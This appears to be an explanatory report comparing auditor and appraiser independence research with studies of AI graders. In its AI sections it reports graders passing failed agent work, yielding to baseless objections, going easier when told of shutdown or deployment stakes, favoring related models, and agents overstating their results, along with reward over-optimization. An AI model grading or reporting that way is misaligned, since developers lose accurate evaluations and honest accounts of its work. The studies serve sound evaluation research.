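In 1981, the economist Linda DeAngelo explained why future fees weaken an auditor's independence. A new auditor must spend time learning the client's books, and the client would bear some of that cost again if it switched auditors. The current auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than the work costs. The client can end those future profits by switching, which gives it power over the auditor. But the auditor also profits from other clients, and might lose many of them if a dishonest audit came to light.

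Suppose each client is worth $1 million in future profits to an audit firm. If the firm gives in to one client, there is a 5% chance that it will be exposed and lose half of its other clients. A firm with 10 other clients would expect to lose $250,000 by giving in, less than the $1 million it would lose if the client left. With 100 other clients, the expected loss is $2.5 million, so the firm does better by refusing. DeAngelo concluded that larger firms should be more independent.

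This argument treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but a partner whose career depends on one big client may see the choice differently. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it collapsed. Large firms' clients may also report more reliable profits because careful companies choose large firms. *Do Big 4 Auditors Enhance Audit Quality?* (Chen, Krishnan and colleagues, 2020) set out to test this possibility. *Does Size Still Matter?* (Zhang and Huang, 2025) found no significant link between audit firm size and audit quality in China.

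### Losing business after reporting weak controls

Since 2004, auditors of larger US companies have also had to give a public opinion on internal controls, the procedures that keep errors out of the accounts, such as requiring a second employee to approve large payments. The opinion is adverse if the auditor finds a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. An adverse opinion embarrasses the managers but is also a sign that the auditor did the job properly, so how clients respond to one is a good test of whether they reward diligence.

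In *Don't make me look bad*, Cowle and Rowe (2019) studied 4,996 yearly records of US audit offices from 2004 to 2016. An office is a firm's local branch, and the average one had 13 clients. They measured how fast each office's client list and fees grew, leaving out clients that left after receiving an adverse opinion, so the results show how the office's other clients and potential clients reacted. They adjusted for the year, the city, the size of the office, lawsuits, past accounting errors and changes in the clients' finances.

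| Time after each additional adverse opinion | Difference in client growth | Difference in fee growth |
|---|---|---|
| First year | −2.2 points | −6.1 points |
| Second year | −0.8 points | −2.9 points |
| Third year | Not detectable | Not detectable |

For an office with 13 clients, 2.2 percentage points is about 0.3 of a client. The office would lose about one client for every three or four adverse opinions it issued, besides any clients that left because of their own adverse opinions. *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022), the published version, also found that offices regained some growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions. Its estimates were 2.8% for client growth and 4.2% for fees, according to CSU College of Business.

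The slower growth may be only partly a punishment. After an office issued adverse opinions, its remaining clients showed fewer warning signs of misstated accounts. Risky companies may have avoided a strict auditor, or the office may have dropped them. Growth slowed more when the criticized client was large. This is consistent with damage to the office's reputation among managers, but a large client's problems could also take up staff time otherwise spent finding new business.

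Cowle and Rowe also looked at companies that had a clean opinion but left an office that had criticized others. The companies' new offices had issued proportionally fewer adverse opinions than the old ones. This is weak evidence that the companies were looking for leniency, because about three-quarters of the office records contained no adverse opinions, so a company that picked its new office at random would usually have ended up with a less critical one.

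Individual auditors also face pressure. Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, tracked which clients audit firms assigned to partners after those partners had issued an adverse opinion. The consequences for partners were worst when the opinion was likely to be more subjective and the client was important to the firm, according to Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners*. A large firm may be able to withstand losing a client, but that does little to protect a partner whom the firm penalizes for the loss.

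### Switching auditors for a better opinion

Opinion shopping is replacing an auditor to avoid an unfavorable opinion. Early US studies compared the last opinion from the old auditor with the first from the new one. They found no general improvement, and some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

Comparing companies' audit opinions before and after they switch auditors can miss successful opinion shopping. Imagine 100 struggling companies that each have an 80% chance of a warning if they keep their auditor and a 62% chance if they switch. If all of them switch, about 62 will still get a warning, and many of those had one the year before. The opinions will look little better than before, even though switching spared about 18 companies a warning.

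Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, introduced a method that estimates both chances, and found that British companies did shop for opinions. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied it to US companies from 1996 to 1998, with 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one. The first step predicts the chance of an unfavorable opinion from the company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it changed auditors. For each company, the model then gives

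gap = P(unfavorable opinion if it keeps the auditor) − P(unfavorable opinion if it switches)

In the second step, Lennox tested whether companies with a larger gap were more likely to dismiss their auditor. They were, even after adjusting for their finances, size and growth. Lennox counted a dismissal as opinion shopping if the gap was above zero, which was true of 142 dismissals, or 17%.

| | Opinion shopping | Other dismissals |
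|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 18.0 points | −1.7 points |
| Median time from dismissal to the end of the financial year | 28 days | 85 days |
| Approved by the audit committee, where one existed | 37.8% | 64.7% |

The late dismissals suggest opinion shopping, because a company that waits has a better idea of what its current auditor will conclude and leaves the new auditor less time to find problems. But the 17% is based on whether a dismissal improved the company's predicted chances of avoiding a bad opinion, not on proof of motive. A company that changed auditors to save on fees would count as an opinion shopper if its predicted chance of a bad opinion happened to fall slightly.

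Later research found opinion shopping in other settings. The American Accounting Association described a study of distressed US companies in which most shopped for opinions. CFO reported that these companies were less likely to receive a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive, but that their accounts contained more misstatements. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* found that companies also shopped successfully for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly where audit firms competed hard for clients.

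A company may also switch auditors because its current one is wrong. In *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019), Chen, Francis and Hou examined companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm. Moving helped companies avoid going-concern opinions, but it succeeded more often for those with a low risk of bankruptcy. These companies tended to choose offices that rarely gave false warnings, and their later profit figures were more reliable than those of companies whose moves did not succeed. For them, the new office may have corrected the old one's mistake.

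### Profits just above zero

In 1997, Burgstahler and Dichev found that unusually few US companies reported a small loss and unusually many reported a small profit. Other researchers found similar patterns around the previous year's profit and around analysts' forecasts. The obvious explanation is that managers adjust estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, to turn a small loss into a small profit. If so, auditors are allowing it, much as appraisers report few values just below the contract price.

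Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 that the pattern could come from how researchers measured profits. Many studies divide profit by the company's share price or market value to compare large and small companies. Investors usually pay less for companies that lose money. A loss of one cent per share is 0.5% of a $2 share price, while a profit of one cent per share is 0.1% of a $10 share price. Dividing by price moves the loss further from zero than the profit, which can create a shortage of small losses even if nobody has altered the accounts.

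Managers can also reach a small profit by cutting advertising or delaying repairs. This may hurt the business, but the profit is real, so the auditor has nothing to correct.

*Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) reports that several studies found the break at zero in annual profits disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A break caused only by measurement error should not have disappeared when the law changed, unless the mix of companies or their share prices changed too.

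Chinese records show more directly what auditors do, because they contain companies' profits before and after the audit. In *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that auditors' corrections made profits steadier from year to year and made the estimates behind them more reliable. The corrections also tended to lower profits, but they did not reduce the break at zero.

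So the auditors were doing useful work, but they did not remove the pattern that many researchers use as a sign of bad auditing. They may have been unwilling to turn a client's small profit into a loss, or the small profits may have been within the accounting rules. The corrections may also have turned some small profits into losses and replaced them by reducing some larger profits to just above zero. Lim, Suwardy and Zhang (2023), in *Audit adjustments and the discontinuity in earnings distribution around zero*, also used audit corrections to ask whether small profits are a valid measure of audit quality.

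The Chinese data contain a clearer case of auditors refusing to accept a client's figures. A company that buys another with its own shares gains from a high share price, so its managers have a reason to exaggerate profits beforehand. In *Earnings management, audit adjustments, and the financing of corporate acquisitions*, Lennox, Wang and Wu compared these buyers with companies that paid cash, before and after the purchase. Auditors made larger downward corrections to profits just before share-funded purchases, and evidence from later regulatory penalties suggested the corrections were justified.

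Making auditors publish more criticism may reduce these private corrections. China introduced mandatory audits of internal controls in stages. In *Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality*, Lennox and Wu (2022) found that auditors corrected profits less once the requirement applied to their clients. They argue that disclosing weaknesses publicly increased conflict with clients, which made auditors less likely to find and correct errors. They also linked the drop in corrections to an increase in misstatements, which suggests that it did not happen because companies had fixed their accounts before the audit.

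### Bans on selling other services

An audit firm that also sells consulting to a client has more to lose if the client leaves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore barred auditors from selling their audit clients most other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.

Two well-known studies of fees from just before the ban give conflicting evidence on whether it was necessary. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditor were more likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between these purchases and the chance of a going-concern opinion among financially distressed companies.

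Neither study tested the ban itself. They compared companies that had chosen to buy different amounts of consulting, and a fast-growing company might both need more consulting and have an unusual pattern of profits. The ban also covered every listed company at about the same time as the law's other reforms, so there is no obvious comparison group. The ban's likely drawback is that auditors lose what they would have learned about a client through other work, and the client has to explain its business to a second firm.

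### Audit committees

Audit committees are supposed to keep managers from choosing who audits their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the committees directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Before that, companies did not have to give committees that responsibility, and some had no committee.

In Lennox's data from the 1990s, audit committees approved auditor dismissals much less often when the dismissals looked like opinion shopping. Committees met about as often in either case, which suggests that they withheld approval because they objected, not because nobody had consulted them. The companies dismissed their auditors anyway, and independent members were then more likely to leave the committee. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out.

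Opinion shopping was about half as common at companies with an audit committee, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for company size. The data also didn't include dismissals that a committee had prevented. The study therefore can't show how much committees deter opinion shopping.

The stronger committees created by the 2002 law did not end the problem either. All of Cowle and Rowe's data come from after the law, when the committees hired the auditors, and audit offices still lost business after issuing adverse opinions. Directors may prefer an easy audit for some of the same reasons managers do, since a public report of weak controls makes the board look bad too.

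### Rotating partners

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand the client over to another partner after five years. The new partner can be from the same firm, so the firm can keep the fees and the files. The rule is meant to end relationships that have become too close, and to make the old partner more careful because someone else will soon see the work.

Chinese data again provide some of the clearest evidence. In a separate 2014 study, Lennox, Wu and Zhang compared how often profits were corrected in the years before and after a required change of audit partner. Corrections were more frequent in the old partner's final year and the new partner's first. This supports both aims of rotation, because the departing partner seems to have fixed problems before the handover and the new one seems to have found problems the old one had missed or accepted.

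Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) found little sign of such a benefit in US inspection records. Audit quality did not decline as a partner stayed longer, and it did not clearly improve after a new partner took over. Auditors worked more hours and charged lower fees early in a new partner's term than later. The extra hours suggest that the new partner had to learn things about the client that the previous partner had known, even with the firm's files at hand. One reason for the better results in China may be that partners there had more uncorrected errors to find.

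### Rotating firms

Rotating the whole firm goes further, because it limits the future fees in DeAngelo's argument. An auditor in the final year of a fixed term has no future fees from that client to lose. Since the 1970s, Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. The European Union introduced a ten-year limit in 2016, which member states can extend if the company invites competing bids or hires two auditors.

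Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied the Italian rule using records of both fees and hours. New audit firms spent more hours on a client in their first year but charged less, then more than made up the discount in later years. Companies' profit figures were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's term. In Italy, then, the harm from lost knowledge seems to have outweighed the benefit of a fresh look, at least at first. However, the rule covered almost every listed company, so the researchers could not compare Italian audits with what they would have been without it.

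Another reason the EU limit is hard to evaluate is that it took effect together with a ban on many non-audit services and a cap on fees for the rest. A change in audit quality after 2016 could come from any of the three.

Rotation may also increase the pressure on auditors to attract new clients by being lenient. If 5% of companies choose a new auditor each year, a ten-year limit would raise that to at least 10%, so audit firms would compete for new clients at least twice as often. Since offices that issue adverse opinions attract fewer clients, a reputation for leniency could become more valuable, even though each existing client would have less leverage over its auditor. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the next auditor itself, as in Gujarat's random assignment, but the Italian and EU rules leave the choice to the company.

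### Public inspection

Until the early 2000s, US accounting firms reviewed one another. Critics thought these peer reviews were too friendly to be credible, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced them with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and publishes reports on the faults it finds in individual audits.

The old reviews were more informative than their critics assumed. Hilary and Lennox (2005) found in *The credibility of self-regulation* that firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a bad one. By contrast, earlier research cited in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that bad PCAOB reports have not significantly reduced US auditors' market share. If clients don't leave after a bad inspection report, its effect has to come from the regulator's own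 powers or from the firm's wish to avoid further criticism.

Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States need a PCAOB-registered auditor, but some governments would not let the board's inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more control weaknesses, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The result partly reflects deterrence, because auditors counted as open to inspection whether or not the board had inspected them. The countries that refused access may have differed in other ways, but because governments rather than auditors made that decision, there is less risk that better auditors simply volunteered for inspection.

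In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox report that when inspectors found more faults in audit firms' work on internal controls, the firms went on to issue more adverse opinions. They did so for companies whose accounts also contained errors, which suggests that the criticism made auditors more accurate and not just harsher. Audit fees rose too, so clients paid for at least part of the improvement.

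The back-checks in Gujarat covered a random fifth of readings, but the PCAOB does not choose the audits it inspects at random, so the share with faults does not measure the quality of a firm's audits overall. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* also cites interviews in which auditors dismissed negative findings as differences in professional judgment, a defense that is harder to make about a chimney reading.

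As of December 2026, the board is still inspecting firms. Its August reports on the six largest firms showed improved results (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*), and an October staff report described continued improvement across a broad range of firms in the 2025 inspections (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Auditors may be making fewer mistakes, but fault rates can also fall because inspectors choose different audits or judge them less strictly.

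The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans in June to revamp its inspections and a new standard on audit firms' internal quality control (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). That standard is due to take effect on December 15 (Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). In November, the board revoked the registration of 97 audit firms, the largest mass revocation in its history (O'Bannon (2026), in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). It also created five enforcement units, including one for international cases and one for the global networks of audit firms (Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). It is too early to tell whether these changes will make auditors more willing to give their clients bad news.

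## Whether AI graders drift toward the score or answer they are shown

AI graders often move toward a score or answer they are shown. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, many gave lower scores after seeing an earlier low score, approved work that had failed, or raised a score when the author objected without evidence. These were mostly shifts in the average. None of the experiments found a spike like the one in appraisals at the contract price, but few were designed to detect one.

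An AI grader is usually a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. A developer gives it a task, an answer to evaluate and often a rubric (a list of criteria), and it returns a score or a verdict such as "pass". A reward model also scores answers, but developers use its scores to train another model to produce answers that score higher. The reward model itself usually learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Developers can also use an ordinary AI grader's scores to train a model.

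### What takes the place of the contract price

A developer chooses an AI grader, writes its instructions and can replace it. A developer who wants a new model to look good could keep the grader that gives the highest scores, just as a lender can drop appraisers who deliver low values. This could happen even though the grader earns no fee and has no clients to lose.

| Home appraisal | AI grading |
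|---|---|
| Contract price | A claimed result, an earlier score, the answer under review or a pass mark |
| Lender that chooses the appraiser | Developer that chooses the grader |
| Low appraisal | Failing verdict |
| Request for reconsideration of value | Objection to the grader's verdict |
| Appraisal made without the contract | Verdict from the same grader without the number |

Unlike a contract price, a score shown to an AI grader does not always push the grade in the direction the developer wants. For example, an earlier failing score could make the grader too harsh.

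A claimed result may already be inflated when the grader sees it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, but the agents' write-ups overstated their results. A grader that relied on such a write-up would be like an appraiser who relied on a contract price that the buyer and seller had inflated.

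AI graders are easier to study than appraisers in one respect, because researchers can give the same grader the same answer twice and change only a sentence in the instructions. Researchers comparing appraisals made with and without the contract had to use two different appraisers, who also worked for different clients.

### An earlier score or label

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score affects a new one. Eight models graded 20 texts of fairly good quality on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In some of the roughly 192,000 evaluations, the instructions described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score below 4. The researchers had picked that score at random, but the instructions presented it as real.

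| Grader | Change in average score | Change in share of texts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

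For every grader except Llama 3.1 8B, the average score fell by more than chance would explain, though some of the drops were tiny. The two increases in the pass rate could be due to chance. The effect was weakest for code reviews, where the average score fell by 0.05.

An earlier grader's low score is normally evidence that a text has problems, so a grader could reasonably give it some weight and lower its own score, as an appraiser might with a contract price. But then an earlier score of 1.0 should have more effect than one of 3.9. In a closer look at one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was shown an earlier score, and the size of that score made almost no difference. Just calling the text a revision lowered the average to 4.80.

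On a summary of another text, however, each additional point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points. The corresponding figure for real estate agents and list prices was 0.67. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only one text in each of these closer tests, so it is unclear which pattern is more typical.

Small changes in wording can also change scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores changed when researchers reordered the rubric or relabeled the points on the scale. Some of the drop in scores when graders saw an earlier score may therefore come from the change in instructions rather than the earlier score itself. Those instructions also gave the attempt number, and Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test the two separately.

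The second experiment used 441 marketing messages that a company had sorted into three categories by whether they complied with its rules. People had supplied the correct labels, and an earlier model had mislabeled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 labeled 21.6% of those 222 messages correctly when it did not see the earlier label, but only 11.3% when it did. Seeing the wrong label also raised the share of messages on which it repeated the error from 65.8% to 81.5%.

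The wrong label also caused new errors. GPT-4.1 labeled 167 other messages correctly on its own, but switched 17 of them to the wrong label after seeing it. A second grader is therefore a poor check on the first if it can see the first grader's verdict.

### Approving work that has failed

A grader can also drift toward the answer it is evaluating. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this "agreement bias" in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They had AI agents attempt about 1,300 tasks on websites and desktop computers, such as finding and buying a product. Graders saw a record of each attempt, including screenshots, and judged whether it had succeeded. Scripts checked the outcomes to determine the correct verdicts.

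The table shows four of the 14 graders in the comparison. The last column shows how far each grader's verdicts overstated the agents' success rate.

| Grader | Failed attempts caught | Successful attempts approved | Overstatement of success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 96% | 41 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 94% | 27 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 90% | 19 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 86% | 8 points |

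The choice of grader could therefore change the agents' apparent success rate by 33 percentage points. A developer who chose the grader with the highest pass rate would get the one that missed the most failures. Andrade and colleagues did not study how developers choose graders, so this shows only how much that choice could affect the reported rate.

Some of the bias may arise because failures are hard to spot. In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product and put the first result in the cart, but it didn't sort by price or pay. Nothing in the record looks wrong unless the grader checks for missing steps like these. Successful attempts rarely look like failures, so even an unbiased grader might make more mistakes in the agent's favor.

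But difficulty doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The same models could often describe what a correct attempt should look like, yet they approved attempts that did not fit the description and wrote reasons to support the verdict. The bias also appeared when the grader and the agent came from different companies. It was worse when the grader could choose only between success and failure. On the website tasks, one method caught 47% of failures when "partial success" was also an option and 36% when it was not.

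A lenient grader deprives an agent of useful criticism. Andrade and colleagues let an agent repeat the website tasks after reading a verdict on its previous attempt. The agent's success rate rose by up to 21 percentage points over three rounds when the verdicts were accurate, but soon stopped rising when they came from an ordinary AI grader.

### Reversing a verdict after an objection

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested something like a request to reconsider an appraisal. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and a simulated user then argued for a different answer. When a model's first answer was wrong, the user always proposed the right answer.

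| How the model saw the other answer | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal message with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Both answers side by side, with reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| "Are you sure?" followed by the other answer | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Formal message with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "The answer should be" followed by the other answer | 75.7% | 92.9% |

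A bare assertion persuaded the models more than a full argument did, but they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when given only an assertion. All eight models except GPT-4o mini abandoned their correct answers less often when they compared both answers side by side than when a user presented the same reasoning as an objection.

The models in this experiment were defending their own answers, not grading someone else's work, so the rates may not carry over to graders. If they did, objecting to every rejection would let a lot of bad work pass. Suppose a grader rejects 100 pieces of work, 80 of them correctly. A bare objection to each rejection would reverse about 19 of the 20 mistaken ones, but also about 61 of the 80 correct ones.

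Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, an AI conference, and score them from 0 to 10. They then replied confidently to each grader's criticisms without offering new evidence. Gemini's scores rose by an average of 0.42 points and GPT's by 0.65. Scores rose for more than 80% of papers and fell for none. The rise was about as large for papers the conference had rejected as for the best ones.

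Wang and colleagues compared the new scores with the original ones, so some of the rise could have come just from asking for a second score. A neutral request to reconsider would have separated the two effects.

Human reviewers respond to objections too, but the content of the objections seems to matter more. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that authors were more likely to gain points when they supported their replies with evidence than when they gave vague or generic ones. Earlier research it cites found that replies generally had only a marginal effect on final scores.

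Authors and developers have little reason to object to a score that is too high, so even a grader that changed scores only when an objection was right would raise the average, as happens with disputed appraisals. Wang and colleagues' results suggest the rise would be larger with an AI grader, because even a wrong objection can raise the score.

### Being told who wrote the work or what depends on it

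An appraiser often knows who will lose if the value is low. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave similar information to three AI graders that judged whether chatbot answers were safe. In some instructions, they told the graders that models with low scores would be retrained or shut down. In others, they told them that models with high scores would be used by millions of people.

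The largest effect was on subtly harmful answers. A grader based on DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide use. A grader that weighs consequences should have become stricter, since wider use makes an unsafe model more dangerous. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models agreeable whenever the stakes seem high.

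The average effect was small and its direction varied, so the evidence of leniency is weaker than the largest effect suggests. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of answers the graders called unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. However, their detailed results show an average fall of only about 1.6 points across the two sets of safety questions, with about 2.7 on one set and 0.5 on the other. In the 72 comparisons in those results, the graders became more lenient in 46, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10.

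Developers may not be able to detect this bias by reading a grader's reasoning. The DeepSeek grader wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences.

Information about the author had a larger effect in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. When they told the models that a paper came from a leading laboratory, Gemini scored it 0.21 points higher and GPT 0.29 points higher. When they said it came from a little-known institution, the scores fell by 0.85 and 0.59. A famous developer that submits work under its own name could therefore gain an advantage without anyone trying to influence the grader.

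### Favoring related models

AI developers often use one model to write training examples for another. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a grader favors models trained on text it wrote. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models choose between the copies' answers.

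The score for a pair of graders measures how much more each one favors its own student than the two graders do on average. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its student to Gemini's in 62% of comparisons, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 38%. GPT-4o's figure is 24% above the average of 50%. If Gemini favors its own student equally, the score for the pair is also 24%.

| Source of the training examples and grader | Favoritism score |
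|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, first student model | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, second student model | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, first student model | −0.1% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, second student model | 1.7% |
| Graders from the same series as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 8.9% |
| Graders from older series by the same companies | 2.8% |

If a student won only because it was better, two graders would not disagree about it in opposite directions. Style seems to explain part of the bias. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The graders could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so the bias was probably not deliberate. It was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

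There is almost no favoritism between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which is hard to explain and means the bias depends on the particular models. Graders may also favor their own work when they have a detailed rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied grading with rubrics in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* because earlier research had not covered it.

Newer models seem to show less favoritism in some tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's safety tests, describes a test of whether Claude models gave a conversation a higher score when told that Claude had written it. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the system card, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favoritism.

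*The Quiet Bundling* also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate their own company's code more favorably. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a grader may ignore a label that names the author and still prefer a familiar style, and because code is easier to check than an essay.

### A shift or a spike

The experiments with AI graders contain little evidence of the abrupt change that appraisals show at the contract price.

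In the creative-writing test, when GPT-4.1 was shown an earlier score, its scores fell from 5 to between 4 and 5 and did not cluster at the earlier score, whether that was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. Graders also did not generally treat the pass mark of 4 as a target, the way appraisers treat the contract price. If they had, they would have lowered many scores only as far as 4, but far fewer texts passed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1. The rise after an objection in the experiment by Wang and colleagues was not a match to a given score either, because the objection named no score.

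Exact agreement did increase in the experiments with labels and multiple-choice answers. But there is nothing in between those options, so a grader that moves toward the one it has seen can only match it. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether graders are generally pulled toward the answer they see or are trying to match it exactly.

A better test would use a scale from 0 to 100 and tell graders that 70 is a pass. If graders behave like appraisers, they should give many scores of 70 and few of 69, and that gap should disappear when they aren't told the pass mark. The test should also include claimed scores that are too high. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only failing earlier scores, so their study does not show how far an inflated claim would raise a score.

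### Reward models and the search for errors

A reward model has a harder job than an ordinary grader because its scores change the work it receives. Training shifts the answers of the model being trained toward whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives too much credit for long answers, the model being trained will learn to write longer ones, whether or not it intends to exploit the error.

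Choosing the best-scoring answer from many has a similar effect, even if the grader is unbiased. Suppose a model writes 100 equally good answers, and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high. A lender that ordered 100 appraisals of the same home and kept the highest would have the same problem.

Consistent errors make the problem worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example of code that an AI grader scored 4 out of 5 and a human expert scored 2. AI graders tend to reward clear names and tidy structure while missing faults that appear only when the program runs. Training against such a grader would encourage tidy code whether or not it worked.

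In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized against a reward model, which scores its answers. They needed far more judgments than people could supply, so they used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people. They trained other reward models on its preferences and then optimized language models against those. At first, the gold-standard score rose along with the training score. Eventually it fell while the training score kept improving, a pattern called over-optimization.

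For training by reinforcement learning, they found that the change in the gold-standard score followed this formula:

R = d(α − β log d)

*d* measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on properties of the reward model, such as its size and how much data it was trained on.

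Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5, using natural logarithms. The true gain is 1.00 when *d* is 1 and peaks at 1.36 when *d* is about 2.7. It then falls to 0.98 when *d* is 5 and to zero when *d* is about 7.4. When *d* is 10, the gain is −1.51, so the model is worse than before training. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would have no reason to stop training at the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in *direct alignment* methods, which learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula also fit these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

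It is still hard to predict where the peak will be. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. They also measured true quality with another model, whose errors could have affected the results.

People can fit work to a grader without training a model on its scores. In a simulation, *LLM-REVal* (2025) used AI reviewers' comments to revise rejected papers and then submitted them to AI reviewers again. After the first revision, the average score rose by 0.30 points for papers written by AI and 0.36 for papers written by people. After two revisions, the reviewers had accepted all the original AI-written papers, but 5% of the human-written ones had still not been accepted after five revisions. The revisions may have made the papers better, but we can't tell from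 the AI reviewers' scores alone.

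## Safeguards for AI graders and reward models

AI graders caught more failures when they wrote down what success would look like before seeing the work, and checking a random sample of their verdicts gave more reliable results than trusting the grader alone. Hiding the author's name and adding more graders helped less than expected. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI evaluations become more accurate when someone other than the developer chooses or pays the evaluator, so the case for that still rests on evidence from appraisers and auditors.

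### Hiding scores, claims and names

A developer can easily blind an AI grader by deleting text from its instructions. Researchers have tested withholding earlier scores, authors' claims about their work, and authors' identities.

Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out earlier scores wherever possible, which avoids the shift they measured. Telling the grader to ignore the score is less reliable. On one summary, an earlier low score reduced GPT-4.1's average score by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 points with a warning to disregard the earlier score, and 0.63 with an instruction to analyze each criterion separately first. The warning worked better in a test with 219 marketing messages, where seeing a wrong label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68% without the warning and to 74% with it.

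*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether to hide an author's claims from AI graders. Coding agents had tried to fix 100 software problems, and automated tests showed which fixes worked. Three AI graders judged each fix on its own, with the agent's closing message about it, and with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. Adding the message about the fix changed the share of failed fixes that each grader passed by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, respectively. All three changes could be due to chance.

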